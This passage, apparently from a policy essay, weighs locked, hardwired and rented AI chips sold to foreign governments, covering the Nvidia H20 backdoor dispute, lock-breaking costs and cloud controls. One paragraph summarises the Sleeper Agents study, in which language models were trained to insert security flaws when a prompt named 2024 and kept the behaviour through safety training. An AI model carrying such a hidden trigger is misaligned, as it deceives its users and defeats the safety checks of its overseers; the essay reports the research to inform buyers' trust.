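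With hardwired chips, the firm could use the built-in model through prompts and adapters without bypassing a lock or altering firmware, so the seller would probably have no copyright claim. The seller could still bring a claim against the ministry for the resale, and against the firm if the firm had knowingly persuaded the ministry to break the contract.

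## Would buyers accept a locked chip, and what else could a seller do?

Contracts and courts give a seller limited power over a foreign ministry, so controls in the chip look attractive. But the ministry has to agree to buy the chip, and it would have to accept a different weakness with each kind of lock. Nobody can improve a hardwired chip's base model, and a chip with an operating licence stops working if the seller doesn't renew the licence.

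The length of an operating licence determines how much risk the buyer and the seller each bear. With a one-month licence, a ministry would have at most a month to replace its systems after a quarrel with the seller. A five-year licence would protect the ministry for most of the chips' useful life, but a seller who discovered misuse in the first week would have to wait almost five years for the chips to stop working.

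The buyer of a hardwired chip also has to trust the model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A buyer who suspected similar behaviour in a hardwired chip couldn't even retrain the base weights. Buyers would probably want the chip to run a model with public weights, or their own model, and would want to know enough about how the chip rounds numbers to compare its answers with those of a software copy.

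### The H20 dispute

China's reaction to the Nvidia H20 shows how a distrustful government may respond to the mere possibility of remote control. The H20 is a less powerful GPU that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US reversed an effective ban on selling the chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents.

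According to China Daily (2025), the regulator gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, doesn't name the experts. Neither ground shows that the H20 contained such a function, but a proposal in the US Congress had been enough to make the regulator question a chip already on sale.

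Nvidia denied at once that its chips had back doors, then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in off-switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and users distrusted it because the government had access.

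Some of this applies to a model lock. An operating licence that the contract discloses isn't a secret back door, but it creates a single point of failure, because anyone who disabled the office that issues licences could eventually stop every chip. An approved-model check without an expiry date avoids that danger. A hardwired chip doesn't depend on a permission that someone could withdraw, although a suspicious buyer would still want to inspect it for hidden circuits.

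Nvidia accepted optional, user-controlled software, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. Fifteen months later, it decided to require some overseas cloud providers to use its own tracking software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

### Chinese purchases after the dispute

Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Several companies had also planned to buy tens of thousands of another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, but in September the same regulator told companies to stop testing it and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With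 AI Uses* (2025).

Nvidia sold only $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitical tensions and growing competition, according to TrendForce.

The United States then permitted sales of the much stronger H200, and Beijing became the main obstacle. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. But on 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them. She didn't explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

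It's hard to tell how much the fear of remote shutdown contributed to this. Beijing also wants to build up its own chip industry, and a security warning helps with that whether or not the danger is real. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By early December 2026 they had ordered more than 10 million of its RTX Pro 5500 desktop GPUs, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*, though Beijing might not let them buy in bulk.

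CNA cites a July report that Chinese officials would allow limited purchases of H200s for training but wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference. This is particularly discouraging for anyone hoping to sell hardwired chips to China, because those chips can only do inference. Inference also keeps a public service running from day to day, so a government worried about dependence has good reason to keep it on domestic chips.

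### Would friendlier governments accept one?

China is an extreme case, because the United States treats it as a rival and it has its own chipmakers. But US allies have also become wary of foreign control. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported on a draft European Commission strategy that warned that others could "weaponise" Europe's dependence on foreign AI infrastructure and software.

An incident earlier that year had made the danger seem more likely. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

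Gulf states have been more willing to accept conditions. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy computing power equal to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Those conditions left both companies free to choose their models, and in return the companies received some of the best chips available. A seller offering an inferior or restricted chip would probably have to charge less, especially if the buyer could get an unrestricted one elsewhere.

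### How quickly does a fixed model age?

A hardwired model stays the same after the chip is made, while competing models improve. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, give a rough idea of how fast. Most questions have ten possible answers, so guessing scores about 10 per cent. The figures below come from the models' developers.

| Model | Released | Weights | MMLU-Pro score |
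|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 48.3% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | August 2025 | 4 billion | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | March 2026 | 9 billion | 82.5% |

By late 2026, Llama was at least 34 points behind the best open model of its size, since that model must be at least as good as the best one in March. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the developers used different test settings and Qwen3.5 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. But the smaller Qwen3 model answers without that reasoning, and it still beat Llama by 21 points with half as many weights. The HC1's coarser rounding could widen the gap.

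This matters little for simple text tasks. A ministry could use Llama 3.1 8B to sort incoming letters by department, copy names and dates from applications into a database, or rewrite official notices in plain language. The model's training data end in December 2023, but it could still answer questions about opening hours or required documents if software put the current information in the prompt.

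For other services, the model's age would be a serious problem. Deciding whether a family with an irregular income qualifies for three overlapping benefits takes several steps of reasoning, and an early mistake makes the later steps wrong. A doctor checking a treatment plan or a team defending government networks would want the best model available. Prompts can't supply the ability an older model lacks, and adapters can supply only part of it.

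Language support is another weakness. Meta officially supports eight languages in Llama 3.1, including English, Spanish, Hindi and Thai, but not Indonesian, Malay or Swedish. A country that speaks one of those unsupported languages could train an adapter or pay for a chip with a different model, as Falk assumes in proposing a nationally adapted model. The buyer would still have to choose that model years before the chip's life ends.

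A seller could offer to replace the chips every two years and take back the old ones. The buyer would get newer models, and the seller could count the returned chips and look for signs of tampering. The buyer would depend on the seller's goodwill, but much less than with an operating licence, because the old chips would keep working if the replacements never came.

### Moving forbidden work to other chips

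A buyer who can't run military models on a locked chip may run them on other hardware. A model as small as ChatBIT, the Chinese military assistant built from Llama, has 13 billion weights, which take up 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each (author's arithmetic). They would fit on many gaming GPUs, so a lock on imported chips would barely slow such a project down.

Larger models are harder to move. Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips have linked desktop GPUs together, trained models on Chinese processors and rented computing power abroad. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that in early tests by ByteDance and others, groups of RTX Pro 5500s could handle the first stage of training for small models. But the card has limited memory, Chinese-made AI chips are scarce, and a US rule of November 2026 has begun to restrict renting.

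Scarcity makes substitutes expensive, which also gives buyers more reason to break a lock. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per GPU, including its share of the server. In the earlier cost test, the expensive method of unlocking 10,000 chips cost $30,000 per chip. At these prices, unlocking would be worthwhile for a buyer if the unlocked chips were as good as H200s (author's arithmetic).

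Locked chips can also help an army indirectly, by freeing unrestricted chips for military use. Suppose a country owns 10,000 ordinary GPUs, of which 8,000 serve hospitals and ministries and 2,000 serve the army. If it imports locked chips and moves the public services onto them, it can give the 8,000 GPUs to the army. The military models then run on chips that the seller never restricted, and the buyer hasn't broken any promise about the new ones.

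Economists know this problem from foreign aid, where a grant for schools can free up a government's own money for other spending. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) looked at 14 countries that had received cheap loans for particular sectors. Governments that got loans for agriculture, education or energy spent less of their own money on those sectors. Only loans for transport and communication went fully to their intended purpose. So the effect is common, but its size depends on what the recipient would have spent anyway.

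Defenders of a lock can reply that it still limits what the sale itself adds. The table continues the example with an order that has as much computing power as 20,000 of the country's GPUs. It shows the most computing power the army could have for models of its own choice if public services kept their current amount.

| What the seller delivers | Available to the army, in GPUs | Increase |
|---|---|---|
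| Nothing | 2,000 | None |
| Chips with a lock that holds | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Chips without a lock | 22,000 | 20,000 |

If the lock holds, the army can't gain more GPUs than the public services were already using. It gains fewer if the locked chips can't do all of the civilian work. If an old hardwired model could take over only 3,000 GPUs' worth of that work, the army would gain 3,000 GPUs. A country with no AI in its public services would have no GPUs to free, though it might buy military chips with money it would otherwise have spent on civilian ones.

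This reply compares a locked sale with an unlocked one, but the locked chips still help the army in the example more than no sale would. A seller that mainly wants to keep computing power from a hostile military should therefore check what the buyer's existing chips are used for before deciding that a lock makes the sale safe.

### Keeping the chips and renting out their use

A seller can let a foreign government use its chips without handing them over. It can rent out computing power, and the customer runs its own models on machines in the seller's data centre. Or it can sell access to a model, and the customer sends prompts over the internet and receives answers.

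| Arrangement | Who chooses the model | Who could see the data | If the seller withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired chip | Seller and buyer, once, before manufacture | Buyer | The chip keeps working |
| Programmable chip with an approved list and operating licence | Buyer, from the approved list | Buyer, and the seller if it demands reports | The chip stops when the licence runs out |
| Rented computing | Customer, within the contract | Customer and possibly the data centre's operator | Access ends at once |
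| Model access | Seller | Customer and usually the seller | Access ends at once |

Renting prevents physical attacks by the customer, who never has physical access to the chip. It also lets the seller cut off a customer who breaks the rules, if the seller finds out. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, faster than most chip exporters could have acted.

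However, Microsoft acted on journalists' reporting. It said it had respected the customer's privacy by looking only at its own business records, not at the stored content. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere. A cloud company that promises not to read its customers' data gives up much of its ability to notice forbidden use, even though the machines are in its own building.

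If a seller puts its GPUs in the customer's country to reduce delays or satisfy local data laws, the government there can seize them and would then have ordinary programmable chips with no lock. A seller worried about this can keep the GPUs at home or in a third country, or add an approved-model check or operating licence to those it places in the customer's country.

For the customer, the main drawbacks are loss of privacy and dependence. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if the data are stored abroad. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French senator under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French public data would never go to the US government without France's consent, though he added that this had never happened.

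Keeping the data in an enclave can reduce this risk, but the attacks of October 2025 showed that enclaves don't reliably protect data from someone with physical access to the server. A seller that rents out chips has that access, so its customers' secrets are still at risk.

### Selling access to a model

Selling access to a model gives the seller the most control. The customer never has the weights and can't load a different model, so the chip doesn't need a lock. The seller can refuse certain requests, keep records, fix a fault for everyone in one day and close accounts. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies after users asked for help with proposals to monitor social media. Those users had described the purpose in their prompts, but an army that asked only for a summary of a maintenance report would be much harder to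 spot.

The seller also cannot always tell who is using its model. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models. So a forbidden user can gain some of a model's abilities even if the weights and chips stay with the seller.

The customer's model stays up to date, but it may change when the customer would rather keep the old version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. A tax office that had spent months testing one version would have to test the replacement before relying on it, whereas the model on a hardwired chip never changes.

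A government could combine the arrangements. It could keep a modest number of hardwired chips for simple services that must keep working during a political dispute or after a cable is cut, such as sorting emergency messages and drafting benefit letters. For harder work, such as checking treatment plans, it could pay for access to a newer model. The seller would export fewer chips, and in a dispute the country would lose access to its best models but keep its basic services.
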